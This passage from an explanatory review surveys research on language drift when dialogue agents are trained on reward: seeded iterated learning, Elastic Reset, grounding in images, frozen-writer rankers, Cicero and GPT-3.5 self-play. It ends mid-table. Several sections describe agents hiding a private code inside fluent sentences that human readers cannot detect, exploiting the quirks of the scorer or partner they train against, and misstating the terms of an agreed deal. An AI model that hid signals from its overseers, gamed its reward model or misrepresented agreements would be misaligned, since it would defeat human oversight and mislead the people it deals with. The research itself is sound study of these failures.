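For the translation game, Lu and colleagues used 4,000 reward steps, 200 imitation steps and 300 receiver steps per round. German BLEU rose by 12.6 points to 28.3, and English BLEU ended where it started, at 29.4. Training on reward alone had raised German BLEU by 11.3 points and lowered English BLEU by 14.9, or by 10.2 according to the paper's text. SIL produced better German than reward training alone, so the agents evidently did not need to drift from English to do well at the task.

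SIL scored only 0.9 points higher in German than supervised self-play with an imitation weight of 1, and 0.3 points lower in English. Human judges who could see the French preferred SIL's translations 63% of the time, which could be chance (p = 0.15). They preferred a human translation to SIL's 77% of the time.

In most rounds, the student's English had a lower NLL than that of the teacher it had just imitated, which is some direct evidence that imitation filters the language. But SIL holds drift back only while the rounds continue, and doesn't make the agents less prone to it. When Lu and colleagues stopped the rounds after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with reward alone, English BLEU immediately began to drop sharply while German BLEU kept rising.

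### What SIL fails to protect

SIL made the messages more typical English, lowering their NLL from 2.49 to 2.15, but did not make them more informative about the pictures. The image-retrieval model found the right picture 21.7% of the time, compared with 21.9% before reward training and 23.7% for supervised self-play.

SIL also handled rare words poorly. For a man cooking burgers on a black grill, the SIL sender wrote "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue", and for a man climbing a rock wall, "a man that the datawall of the datad". These agents build rare words from fragments, and here the fragments don't form real words. The original model had also mistranslated both captions, so SIL had no correct usage to preserve, but the original had at least used real words. The recurring "data" looks like an error passed from teacher to student. Nothing in the procedure would correct it, because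 the student never sees human text again.

Under SIL, the agent can lose much of the variety of human language. If the teacher always records the same phrasing of a caption, each round of imitation makes the alternatives less likely. In follow-up experiments by Lu and colleagues, SIL kept English BLEU high, but the agent assigned human translations much lower probability than it did under supervised self-play.

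Sullivan and Koller prove that supervised training on a fixed dataset keeps language drift below a finite limit. The proof doesn't extend to SIL, because the student trains on a new dataset in every round, generated by a teacher that may already have drifted.

### Putting human data back into the teacher's training

Supervised seeded iterated learning (SSIL) combines seeded iterated learning with supervised self-play. The teacher trains on the combined loss of supervised self-play, so it learns from human examples and reward at the same time. The student still learns only from the teacher's messages. Lu and colleagues set the imitation weight α to 0.5 in their main experiments.

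SSIL matched the other two methods on German and finished with the highest English BLEU. It also avoided the late collapse of supervised self-play. Around the time of that collapse, the gradients of supervised self-play's two losses came to oppose each other, which did not happen in SSIL. SSIL only partly fixed SIL's other weakness, because its sender assigned human text a higher likelihood than the SIL sender did, but still a lower one than supervised self-play did.

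The stage at which human data is added seems to matter. The researchers also tried adding human examples to the messages the student imitates, instead of to the teacher's training, but this was unstable and very sensitive to the proportion of human examples. They suggest that mixing two styles of language disrupts the imitation phase, which works by favouring regular patterns in the examples.

The combined method, SSIL, takes longer to train than SIL. Over 200,000 training steps, SIL took 18 hours, one hour more than training on reward alone, while SSIL took 24 hours, the same as supervised self-play. SSIL also requires developers to keep suitable human data, which SIL does not.

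### A failed replication

In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023), Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues rebuilt the translation game with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Seeded iterated learning (SIL) did worse than training on reward alone in both languages.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 23.8 | 36.2 |
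| Reward only | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| SIL | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Supervised self-play | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Repeated resets to the original sender | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| Elastic Reset | 33.0 | 36.3 |

Noukhovitch and colleagues worked with SIL's inventors for many months but could not reproduce one of its basic results, that a student sender can outperform the teacher it imitates. They suspect the cause is their starting models, which translated better than the original ones. Their experiments also had less drift to prevent. With recurrent networks like those in the earlier studies, training on reward alone lowered English BLEU by only 2.6 points. They think the drop was small mainly because they did not train far beyond the point where the task score levels off.

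These results make SIL hard to recommend without a trial run. A developer can test it by comparing the student's messages with the teacher's after each imitation phase. If the student's messages are no closer to normal English, imitation is not filtering out the drift.

### Elastic Reset

Noukhovitch and colleagues propose a simpler method that moves the model's parameters back towards earlier values at intervals, with no imitation phase. Training involves three sets of parameters: the original model, the working model that learns from reward, and a running average of the working model. After each step, the average changes as follows:

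new average = (1 − η) × working model + η × old average

The decay η is close to 1, so the average follows the working model slowly. At each reset, the working model takes the average's parameters, and the average then returns to the original model. Suppose one parameter starts at 0 and has reached 10 in the working model and 6 in the average. The reset changes it to 6 in the working model and 0 in the average, and reward training continues.

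Some learning rules also train a value function, a separate network that estimates the final reward from a partly written text. Elastic Reset does not reset this network, so the model repeats part of its training with better estimates of which words earn reward. In a test on film reviews, the model reached the same reward with less drift when the value function kept learning than when it was frozen.

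In the translation game, the published settings were η = 0.99 and a reset every 23,000 steps. If the average updates after every step, it reflects little beyond the last few hundred steps by the time of a reset, and the original model's share is effectively zero. Returning the average to the original would then make almost no difference. The paper's film-review plots show an average that lags much further behind, which suggests less frequent updates. Anyone who implements the method should check the published code for how often the average updates.

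In the translation game, Elastic Reset kept English BLEU at its original level and came within 0.2 points of the best German score. The timing of the final measurement helped, because the second reset came at step 46,000 of a 50,000-step run and left the agents little time to drift again. Comparing English and German scores throughout the run is a better test, and there too Elastic Reset had the best English of any method at each German score it reached.

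Noukhovitch and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a small language model, to complete film reviews as positively as possible. They compared Elastic Reset against the widely used policy-gradient method PPO with a KL penalty. Elastic Reset finished with a slightly higher sentiment score (0.611 against 0.596) and slightly lower perplexity on human reviews (33.32 against 33.45), but both differences are within the margin of error. Its advantage was clearer when they compared the models at equal reward during training.

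Their largest test used LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, which learned to answer technical questions from a reward based on users' votes.

| | Before reward training | PPO with KL penalty | Elastic Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in reward | – | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Perplexity on human text | 4.43 | 4.62 | 4.57 |
| Programming problems solved at the first attempt | 11.0% | 7.8% | 11.0% |

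The programming result is the most useful of these for a developer because it shows that the model kept an ability the reward did not measure. It is less informative about drift in dialogue, since a model can write working code and still use words in ways that only its training partner understands. None of these experiments tested the messages with people or an unfamiliar receiver. Choosing when to reset is also partly guesswork. Noukhovitch and colleagues reset the model when it appeared to be overfitting, and they call the method sensitive to the timing, though the interval between resets made little difference in the film-review task.

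### Use with large models since 2025

SIL, SSIL and Elastic Reset appear to have no published uses with large language models in 2025 or 2026, although a version under another name could exist. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) trains a language model with rewards based on how well a listener understands it. The paper cites the SIL paper on semantic drift but relies on a fixed listener to prevent drift.

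The resets in recent work mostly update the reference model of a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that updating the reference at intervals worked better than using a weaker penalty from the start or weakening it gradually. *Scaling Up RL* combines this update with clearing the optimizer's stored state, after one run's performance on programming problems dropped suddenly. Unlike Elastic Reset, updating the reference does not pull the model back towards its original language.

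Memory requirements probably don't explain why developers have passed over Elastic Reset. Its running average can sit in ordinary computer memory instead of on the graphics processors. In the LLaMA-7B test, reward training changed only a small set of added parameters, so the average had to cover only those.

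## Tying words to images and other perception

Rewarding agents for fluent English cannot by itself stop word meanings from drifting, because a fluent message can still mean the wrong thing. Grounding addresses this drift by tying words to something outside the conversation, such as the picture they describe.

In an early version of this approach, *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) trained a sender that used single words. The sender alternated between a game of picking out images and labelling objects with their ordinary names. Many of the symbols it used in the game then matched the names people use.

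### A reward with three terms

Lee and colleagues applied the idea to whole sentences in the translation game, where every French caption has a matching picture. The two agents never see the picture. A separate model uses it during training to help score the sender's English message:

reward = log p(German caption | message) + β_LM × log p(message) + β_G × log p(picture | message)

The German term is the task reward. The fluency term comes from a language model and is high when the message is likely English. The picture term comes from a frozen image-retrieval model and is high when the message fits its own picture better than it fits others. Lee and colleagues chose the weights β_LM and β_G by trying a range of values. Giving the fluency reward word by word led to worse results. They suspect that the sender optimized for this frequent signal and neglected the task.

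Fluency and accuracy can conflict. Suppose a caption describes an old man in a black jacket. If the language model gives "black" a probability of 1 in 50 at that point, including the word lowers log p(message) by about 3.9. If four pictures show old men in jackets and only one jacket is black, naming the colour raises the right picture's probability from 1/4 to nearly 1, which adds about 1.4 to log p(picture | message). The fluency term therefore favours leaving out the colour, while the German and picture terms favour keeping it.

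With a language model trained on Wikipedia articles, the average scores over three runs were:

| Terms added to the German reward | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Picture | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Fluency | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Fluency and picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

English BLEU was 27.18 before reward training, so the two terms together reversed about three quarters of the drop. They also improved the German. The picture term alone did little for the English, probably because a retrieval model can match a broken sentence to the right picture.

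### Fluent messages with details missing

The sender trained with only the fluency term wrote messages that were slightly more likely under a Wikipedia-trained language model than those of the sender trained with both the fluency and picture terms, but its English BLEU was two points lower. For the old man in the black jacket, it wrote "an old man in a jacket looking on the table", and the German translation also left out the colour. The sender trained with both terms kept "black", and the receiver kept it in the German.

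Adjectives suffered most. When a human translation of a TED talk contained an adjective, the sender used the same one 32% of the time after unconstrained training, 21% with the fluency term and 33% with both terms. For nouns, the figures were 38%, 39% and 43%.

The fluency-only sender also overused quotation marks, which are common in the text used to train language models but rare in captions. It put them after the full stop in both sample messages that Lee and colleagues print. The sender gains nothing by ending a message early, so it may have filled the remaining space with whatever the language model penalized least.

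Lee and colleagues still found some swapped word meanings under the fluency reward, such as "punk" for "child", though fewer than in unconstrained training. They found none when they added the picture term.

### How much the pictures add

The choice of text for the language model mattered more than the pictures did:

| Language model trained on | English BLEU, fluency term only | English BLEU, with pictures |
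|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 21.63 | 23.65 |
| MS COCO captions | 25.05 | 26.24 |
| Flickr30k captions | 24.85 | 25.99 |
| All three | 23.60 | 24.75 |

Without pictures, switching the training text from Wikipedia to COCO captions raised English BLEU by 3.4 points. Adding pictures raised it by 2.0 points for the Wikipedia model, but by only 1.1 to 1.2 for the others. The model trained on all three sources did worse than either caption model despite having more text, perhaps because the Wikipedia text outweighed the captions.

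Lee and colleagues report that every improvement from pictures was statistically significant, but they tested only one run of each method. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 1.9 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Some of the help may also have come from text. The retrieval model was trained on Flickr30k, which also supplied the pictures for the translation game, so its training data probably included English captions of those pictures. The sender was never trained on the captions, but the picture term could still reward it for using similar words. The term would probably help less if the retrieval model had not been trained on captions of similar scenes.

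The method needs a picture for every message during training, but not afterwards. Captions are an ideal case because they describe what is visible. In bargaining, a picture could help fix the meaning of "hat" and "ball", but there is no obvious picture of "final offer" or "only if you give me the book". An agent could therefore keep using nouns correctly while the words that commit it to a deal drift in meaning.

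The sender can also learn to exploit the model that scores it. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* notes that a speaker can exploit statistical quirks even in a fixed listener, and an image-retrieval model used as a reward has the same weakness.

### Captions that help a listener find the image

Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, used an image-based reward without any fluency term. They started with ClipCap, a captioning model trained on human captions, and used it to caption an image. CLIP, a frozen retrieval model, then used the caption to pick out that image from among 99 random distractors. The reward was the log probability that CLIP assigned to the correct image. They updated the captioner with REINFORCE, using no human captions at this stage.

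Their most informative test used Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with the descriptions website owners had attached to them. People had a harder task than CLIP because the researchers chose nine similar images as distractors.

| Captions | CLIP finds the image among 100 | People find the image among 10 | BLEU against human captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 81.6% | 42.8% | – |
| Captioner before reward training | 82.5% | 36.2% | 7.3 |
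| Captioner after reward training | 94.4% | 47.6% | 3.9 |

BLEU fell by almost half, but people understood the captions better. With 500 image sets per caption type, the 11.4-point gain over the original captioner is unlikely to be due to chance, though the 4.8-point lead over human captions could be.

The human captions were often poor descriptions. One read "digital art selected for the #", and the original captioner reproduced it exactly. After reward training, the captioner wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". It also used more colour words, while adjectives such as "new" and "other" were more typical of the human captions. Dessì and colleagues also tested the captioner on COCO images, which have plainer human captions, and found that reward training had raised its BLEU score there from 8.5 to 14.0. BLEU on the original collection had fallen largely because the captioner was losing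 that collection's style.

Several differences could explain why the captions stayed fluent when the picture term alone hardly helped the translation agents, but the results don't show which ones mattered. CLIP was frozen, whereas the translation receiver was learning and could adapt to broken English. Dessì and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.0000001, compared with an initial 0.001 in the translation game, and their captioner contained GPT-2, which had been trained on far more English.

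An inaccurate caption can still help someone find an image. In one example, the trained captioner wrongly called a cartoon figure a bird but mentioned its pink nose, and the person chose the right image. The reward encourages any detail that separates the target from the distractors, even if the rest of the sentence is wrong. Dessì and colleagues suggest switching between several retrieval models during training to make the captioner less likely to fit the quirks of one.

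More recent work looks for a more detailed signal than a single score per caption. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) uses one model's estimates of a listener's gaze to train another model to refer to objects. Gaze can indicate which words helped the listener's search, so a reward based on it could give those words more credit.

### Agents that report what they observe

Some agents don't write words at all. They send each other lists of numbers, which reward training can turn into any code that works. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, tried to make such messages readable with a method called LangGround:

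1. Have agents based on GPT-4 play the task in text, and record what each one observed, did and wrote.
2. Convert each written message into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. Train new agents on the task reward, with a loss that moves their messages towards the embedding of what GPT-4 wrote in the same situation.
4. To read an agent's message, find the recorded GPT-4 sentence with the closest embedding.

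The total loss for the new agents is

loss = reward loss + λ × Σ (1 − cosine(agent's message, embedding of GPT-4's message))

The language term applies only when the agent's observation and action match a recorded example. Li and colleagues collected between 1,893 and 2,550 examples per task. They set the term's weight, λ, to 1 for a game in which three predators search a grid for prey, and to 10 for a rescue task in which three agents find and defuse bombs. The agents failed to learn the task if λ was too high, and their messages did not align with English if it was too low.

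The agents' messages became much less similar to GPT-4's as fewer of the possible situations had language examples. On a larger grid, the average cosine similarity was 0.78 when every situation had examples. When only some did, the similarity in the situations without them was 0.67 with three quarters covered, 0.30 with half and 0.19 with a quarter.

High similarity can also hide an important error. For prey at position (1,1), which the agents had not seen in training, the example message translates as "Moving up to converge on prey location at (1,0) for capture". The message gives the wrong square, but the average similarity for that position was 0.81, the same as for another new position whose example was correct.

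The translation step always returns a sentence that GPT-4 wrote, so the English stays fluent whatever the agents do. If the agents start using small differences between their lists of numbers as a private code, a person reading the nearest sentence won't see the code.

Li and colleagues tested the messages on an unfamiliar partner by putting two trained agents in a team with one GPT-4 agent. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, so lower is better. The comparison agents had learned to encode what they observed, but without any link to English.

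| Trained agents in the team | Prey search, neighbouring squares visible | Prey search, own square only | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGround | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Encode observations, no English | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| No communication | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

LangGround agents were faster at finding prey but slower in the rescue task. Each average comes from only 24 games with widely varying results, so none of the differences between the top two rows is clear. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of people, so the experiment does not show that people could work with these agents.

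In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) had their agents communicate in words. A set of rules describes each observation in a very small language, for example by giving the direction of the prey, and the agents learn to produce and understand these descriptions. The task reward trains their actions, while the descriptions train the language components. This removes most of the incentive for drift, but the agents can report only what the rules describe.

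These agents outperformed a LangGround-style baseline on all five tasks. When Toquebiau and colleagues mixed agents from separate training runs, the baseline lost about as much performance as agents with no grounding in language, while the word-using agents declined only moderately. The baseline's messages contained four numbers, compared with 256 in the original LangGround, so the comparison may understate what that method can do. When the researchers inserted direction words by hand, the agents generally became more likely to move in the stated direction, though the effect of "west" was less clear.

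Du, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep LangGround's alignment with GPT-style messages in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, but compress each message into discrete symbols. They also add a loss that makes an agent's messages resemble those its teammates send within five time steps. They report better performance, efficiency and readability than earlier methods, including LangGround. But agreement between teammates does not itself favour English, so readability still depends on the language examples.

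### When grounding is worth its cost

Grounding is most useful when messages describe things that a camera or program can record, and when a wrong detail would matter more than clumsy grammar. It would suit a robot that reports where an injured person is, particularly if its training data already pairs observations with descriptions. Developers who would have to collect those pairs should first try a language model or imitation data from the same kind of conversation. In the translation game, better-matched text helped more than pictures did. Lu and colleagues later kept English BLEU at its original level with an imitation loss and no pictures, though they used a different learning rule.

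For a negotiating agent, the game's records are likely to be more useful than pictures. A program can check whether an agent that writes "I will take two hats" then records a deal with two hats, and whether it makes another proposal after a "final offer". None of these studies tested such checks as a remedy for drift. Developers who reward an agent for passing them, or for matching images, should evaluate the result with a scorer not used in training.

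## Rewarding the choice of message while a frozen model supplies the wording

Imitation losses, penalties and pictures all counteract the reward's effect on the agent's wording. Developers can instead use the reward to train only the agent's choice of message, and leave the wording to a model that was trained on human text and then frozen.

### Ranking three offers

Suppose an agent is bargaining over one book, two hats and three balls. The book is worth 1 point to it, each hat 3 and each ball 1. A frozen model proposes three offers:

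| Offer | Initial probability | Points if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Average points | Probability after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You can have the hats if I get the rest." | 50% | 4 | 100% | 4.0 | 40.5% |
| "I'd like the hats and the book." | 30% | 7 | 80% | 5.6 | 42.6% |
| "I need the hats and all the balls." | 20% | 9 | 40% | 3.6 | 16.9% |

Each offer also has a learned score, which starts at zero. The agent picks an offer with a probability proportional to

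frozen model's probability × exp(learned score)

At first the agent averages 4.4 points. On average, a policy-gradient update with a step size of 1 changes each offer's score by the offer's probability times the difference between its average points and 4.4. The score for the hats and the book rises by 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36, and the other two fall by 0.20 and 0.16. With more training, the agent will almost always ask for the hats and the book.

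Updates never change the wording of the offers. A message like "i i can i i everything else" is not on the list, so training cannot make it more likely, even if a partner would respond well to it. In a real agent, a network computes the scores from the conversation and the item values, so it can rank offers it has not seen before.

### Choosing among twenty captions

Lazaridou and colleagues tested this idea in their game of describing one of two cartoon scenes to a listener. They trained a captioning model on human captions and then froze it. The captioner sees only the target scene, so it often mentions things that both scenes contain. It samples 20 captions, and a ranker that sees both scenes chooses one. Only the ranker learns from the reward, which is +1 if the listener picks the right scene and −1 otherwise.

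They built two kinds of ranker. The product-of-experts ranker compares each caption with a combined representation of the two scenes and, in one version, multiplies the result by the captioner's probability for the caption. The noisy-channel ranker estimates the probability that the caption refers to the target rather than the other scene, then multiplies it by the captioner's probability. Suppose the captioner gives "Mike has a hat" a probability of 0.10 and "Jenny is wearing a funny hat" 0.06. If Mike has a hat in both scenes, the ranker gives the target a probability of 0.5, and the first caption scores 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.050. If Jenny's hat appears only in the target and the ranker gives the target a probability of 0.95, the second caption scores 0.06 × 0.95 = 0.057 and is chosen.

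In the comparison speakers, reward changes the captioner itself, and some versions add a KL penalty or a captioning loss on human data. The table shows how often each listener picked the right scene on the harder pairs. The last column gives results for speakers trained with a frozen listener instead of a learning one.

| What reward changed | Training partner | Frozen listener | People | People, after training with the frozen listener |
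|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (most likely caption) | 77% | 73% | 78% | – |
| Captioner, no safeguard | 82% | 63% | 62% | – |
| Captioner, with KL penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% | 75% |
| Captioner, with imitation weight 0.1 | 94% | 71% | 71% | 68% |
| Captioner, with imitation weight 1 | 90% | 69% | 69% | – |
| Product-of-experts ranker | 92% | 81% | 81% | 86% |
| The same, with caption probability | 91% | 83% | 78% | – |
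| Noisy-channel ranker | 83% | 84% | 86% | 87% |

Whenever reward changed the captioner, people were worse at finding the scene than with the original captions. Raising the imitation weight from 0.1 to 1 made the messages much more probable as English (the average log probability rose from −18.1 to −10.7), but didn't help people find the scene. People did better with the noisy-channel ranker than with the original captions. Each human figure comes from 400 judgements, so differences of less than about five points could easily be chance.

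The improvement did not come from drawing 20 captions instead of one. When the speaker drew 20 and sent the one to which the captioner gave the highest probability, people scored 77%. But the rankers, besides using a frozen captioner, received both scenes, whereas the captioner trained on reward, with or without a KL penalty, received only the target. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from freezing the wording.

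### How a private code can survive in ordinary sentences

A speaker that only chooses among fluent, true sentences can still send a hidden signal. Suppose the captioner always offers at least one caption about Mike and one about Jenny. The speaker and a learning listener could come to use captions about Mike for the darker scene and captions about Jenny for the brighter one. The listener would then always choose correctly, even when the caption is true of both scenes. Choosing among 20 captions can convey up to 4.3 bits, and telling two scenes apart takes only one bit.

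The results are consistent with some drift of this kind. With the product-of-experts ranker, the training partner scored 11 points higher than people did, although the captioner had not changed. With the noisy-channel ranker, people scored slightly higher than the partner. This may be because the noisy-channel ranker has to rate how well a caption fits each scene separately, which leaves less room for arbitrary associations. Lazaridou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

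Training with the frozen listener raised the product-of-experts ranker's success rate with people from 81% to 86%. But the ranker scored 93% with the frozen listener, so it had probably learned some of that listener's quirks.

The ranker can also make the writer's mistakes more common. If a captioner sometimes wrongly writes that a tent is in a tree, and the training partner happens to find the right scene from that caption, the reward will train the ranker to choose captions like it. People would then see more false captions even though the captioner itself was no less accurate.

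### Sentence plans

A negotiator can choose a plan before it has any sentences to rank. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, built an agent for the item-division game that picks one of 50 numbered plans and then turns it into a sentence. They did not label the plans by hand but learned them from the human negotiations:

1. Assign each human message to the plan that best predicts the reply and the likely deal. The network that makes these predictions sees the plan numbers but not the words of the messages.
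2. Train a writer to produce each message from its plan and the conversation so far. The writer does not see what the items are worth to the agent.
3. Train a chooser to pick a plan from the conversation, the pool and the agent's item values.
4. Have the agent negotiate with another model, and let the reward change only the chooser.

The first step groups messages by their effect, so differently worded messages can share a plan. With two books, a hat and two balls in the pool, one plan produced both "i can give you the hat and 1 ball" and "i would like the books and a ball", which propose the same split. The writer does not receive the item values, so only the plan can make its messages serve the agent's interests.

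Yarats and Lewis had models negotiate with each other and found that training all the parameters on reward produced high scores but poor language. When they trained only the part that chooses the message, scores rose and the model still predicted human messages well. They then ran 1,415 dialogues on Mechanical Turk, in which people negotiated with the agents or with each other and rated their partner's language from 1 to 5.

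| Agent | Points | Language rating |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word, imitation only | 5.30 | 3.56 |
| Word by word, with reward training | 6.01 | 3.52 |
| Sentence plans, imitation only | 5.42 | 3.68 |
| Sentence plans, with reward training | 6.26 | 3.60 |
| Sentence plans, with simulated continuations | 7.45 | 3.55 |
| People | 6.64 | 3.85 |

Reward training helped both kinds of agent and barely changed their language ratings, so the ratings give no evidence that freezing the model that supplies the wording preserved the English better than the 2017 approach, which mixed in imitation updates. The difference in repetition was clearer. The agent with sentence plans repeated a message in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% for a model trained on reward and imitation together.

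The highest score came from an agent that simulated the rest of the conversation under several plans before it spoke. This takes more computation per message but changes no parameters, so it cannot cause the kind of drift that training does. However, it brought back the old fault of claiming to accept a deal while changing its terms, as in "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats" after an offer of two. Only agents that simulated continuations did this.

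Freezing the model that supplies the wording also leaves its ordinary mistakes in place. In 1,000 dialogues, the sentence-plan model contradicted itself within a single message 23 times, for instance by demanding the hat and then offering it. A comparison model without plans did so 11 times. The sentence-plan model wrote far more new sentences, though, which gave it more opportunities for such mistakes.

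### Dialogue acts

A developer must read examples to find out what each numbered plan does. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) instead uses readable dialogue acts, such as propose(price=150), inquire and agree. A parser uses hand-written rules to turn each incoming message into an act. A manager, the only part that learns from reward, picks the next act. A generator then finds a human message that performed the same act in a similar context, such as "How about [price]?", and fills in the new price.

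They tested the system on the item-division game and on a new task in which a buyer and a seller bargain over the price of an item on Craigslist, a classified ads site. For comparison, they trained agents that chose every word themselves. All the agents trained with a frozen imitation model as their partner, and none received imitation updates during reward training. People then chatted with the agents and rated how human their behaviour seemed, from 1 to 5.

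| Reward | Craigslist, words | Craigslist, acts | Item division, words | Item division, acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Agent's own gain | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Fairness | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Long conversations | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The word-level agents had mostly collapsed into a few stock sentences. On Craigslist, the three most frequent sentences made up 81.6% of what the agent that sought its own gain wrote, and 100% of what the other two wrote. One agent told a seller "it's in good condition condition" about the seller's own fitness tracker. A frozen partner alone did not prevent the language from degenerating here, a question the 2017 negotiation study had left open.

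The act-level agents kept most of their human-likeness, but they did not necessarily negotiate better. In the item game, training the act-level agent for its own gain cut its rate of agreement with people from 67% to 38% and its average score from 5.2 points to 3.3. It had learned to insist on one offer because its training partner usually gave in, and freezing the model that supplies the wording does not prevent this kind of exploitation.

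Named acts let developers correct the strategy by hand. He et al. combined a model that predicted the type of act with rules for the details, such as offering a price halfway between the two sides' proposals. This agent was not trained with reward, but in the item game it scored 5.2 points, reached a deal 72% of the time and received a human-likeness rating of 4.2. On Craigslist it was also rated more human (3.6) than any other agent.

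More recently, *Hierarchical Agenda Reasoning for Strategic Multi-Turn Dialogue Agents* separates goals from tactics in large language model agents that negotiate. The method is meant to help agents revise their strategy when an opponent responds unexpectedly, not to remedy language drift.

### Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent built at Meta that separates planning from wording on a much larger scale. Its planner chooses an intent, a set of moves for Cicero and the player it is talking to. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then writes a message that fits the intent, such as a request for support in taking Bulgaria.

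The language model learned to write from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games. To teach it to follow intents, Bakhtin and colleagues had another model label each message with the moves both players would probably make if the conversation ended there. They trained the labelling model on exchanges that appeared honest, because lies about moves would have taught it to connect messages with the wrong plans.

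Self-play trained only the planner, in games without dialogue, so the wording never received a reward. A KL penalty kept the planner's moves close to human play. When experts checked messages in 126 situations, 93% were consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% from a model given the board but no intent. Further filters removed nonsense and messages that contradicted the intent. In a test, the filter for contradictions discarded 24% of messages and caught 65% of the faulty ones.

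Cicero played 40 games in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice its opponents' 12.4%. These results show that an agent can combine planning from self-play with messages people understand, but they don't show that the messages caused its success.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested this in 24 new games with people. Cicero won 20 of them. It persuaded people to adopt a suggested move in 10.9% of its attempts, while people persuaded each other in 21.1% of theirs. People thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. However, Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did, according to an automatic and rather imprecise detector.

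They also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. Copies that could send messages about moves gained only 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than copies that sent random messages from old games. The estimate ranged from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.9. Cicero avoided drifting into a private code, but apparently won mostly through its moves.

### What the frozen writer cannot say

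An agent of this kind can only choose among the messages its frozen model produces, so even a perfect ranker fails when none of them suits the situation. If one sample in ten is suitable, a set of 20 will contain at least one suitable message 88% of the time. If only one in a hundred is, that falls to 18%. Lazaridou and colleagues warn that their method would work poorly with a general model such as GPT-2, whose samples may have little to do with the task. Their captioner took the target scene as input, so most of its samples were at least relevant.

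A plan can also require a message that people rarely write. Diplomacy players seldom tell a victim about a coming attack, so when Cicero planned one, the intent could be unlike anything in its language model's training data. And because intents contained only moves, the planner had little control over questions, explanations or when to reveal information. More detailed intents would give the planner more control, but Bakhtin and colleagues found that they were harder to label and more likely to fall outside the language model's training data. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) notes that the approach also required extensive human data and specialized components.

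The meaning of a plan code can still drift. Freezing the writer keeps the sentences that a plan produces the same, but training can still change when the agent uses the plan and how a learning partner responds to it. In Jacob and colleagues' strategy game, the receiver reinterpreted "swordman" even though the senders' instructions came from a fixed list. If agents exchange plan numbers directly, or if training also updates the writer, the link between a plan and its English sentences can change too.

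Developers can check for this by recording, before and after reward training, which sentences each plan produces, when the agent uses it and how a frozen partner responds. They should also find out how much a better choice of message could help. When Lazaridou and colleagues had a person pick the most helpful human caption, another person found the right scene 97% of the time, compared with 81% for a random caption (50 rounds each). If a person choosing from the frozen model's proposals does no better than random selection, the developer needs a better model to write the proposals before training a ranker.

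## Self-play and reward training with large pretrained models

Most of the dialogue agents described so far were small networks that learned English from a few thousand conversations or captions. Developers now start from language models trained on far more text. Self-play can degrade more of such a model's English, but the model also starts with a much stronger tendency to write it. The self-play studies below report nothing like the "to me to me to me" of 2017, but few of them measured wording, and in one the model learned a private convention that made it nearly useless to human partners.

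### The item-division game with GPT-3.5

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to the game of books, hats and balls. They used GPT-3.5, then the most capable model that the public could fine-tune, and dropped both of the 2017 safeguards. Neither copy stayed frozen, and in the main experiments the model trained on no human negotiations. It started from a written prompt that explained the rules. Training repeated these steps up to ten times:

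1. Have two copies of the current model play 500 games, and save each game from both players' sides.
2. Keep the transcripts that scored above the average.
3. Fine-tune the model to predict the transcripts that remain.

Researchers call this filtered behaviour cloning. It resembles a policy gradient that weights every kept conversation by 1 and the rest by 0, so it never directly lowers the probability of the words in a poor conversation.

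Liao and colleagues also varied the reward, using

reward = own points + λ × partner's points

Setting λ = 0 gives the original game, with λ = 1 the players share all their points, and with λ = −1 one player's gain is the other's loss. In tests, people played 1,175 games of the original and shared versions. The trained scores below are the best from any round, while the agreement rates come from the model after all ten rounds.

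| Reward | Points with a copy | Points with people | Deals with a copy | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points, before training | 0.4 | 0.8 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| Own points, after training | 5.8 | 4.9 | 96.4% | 76.5% |
| Shared points, before training | 0.7 | 4.6 | 6.8% | 32.7% |
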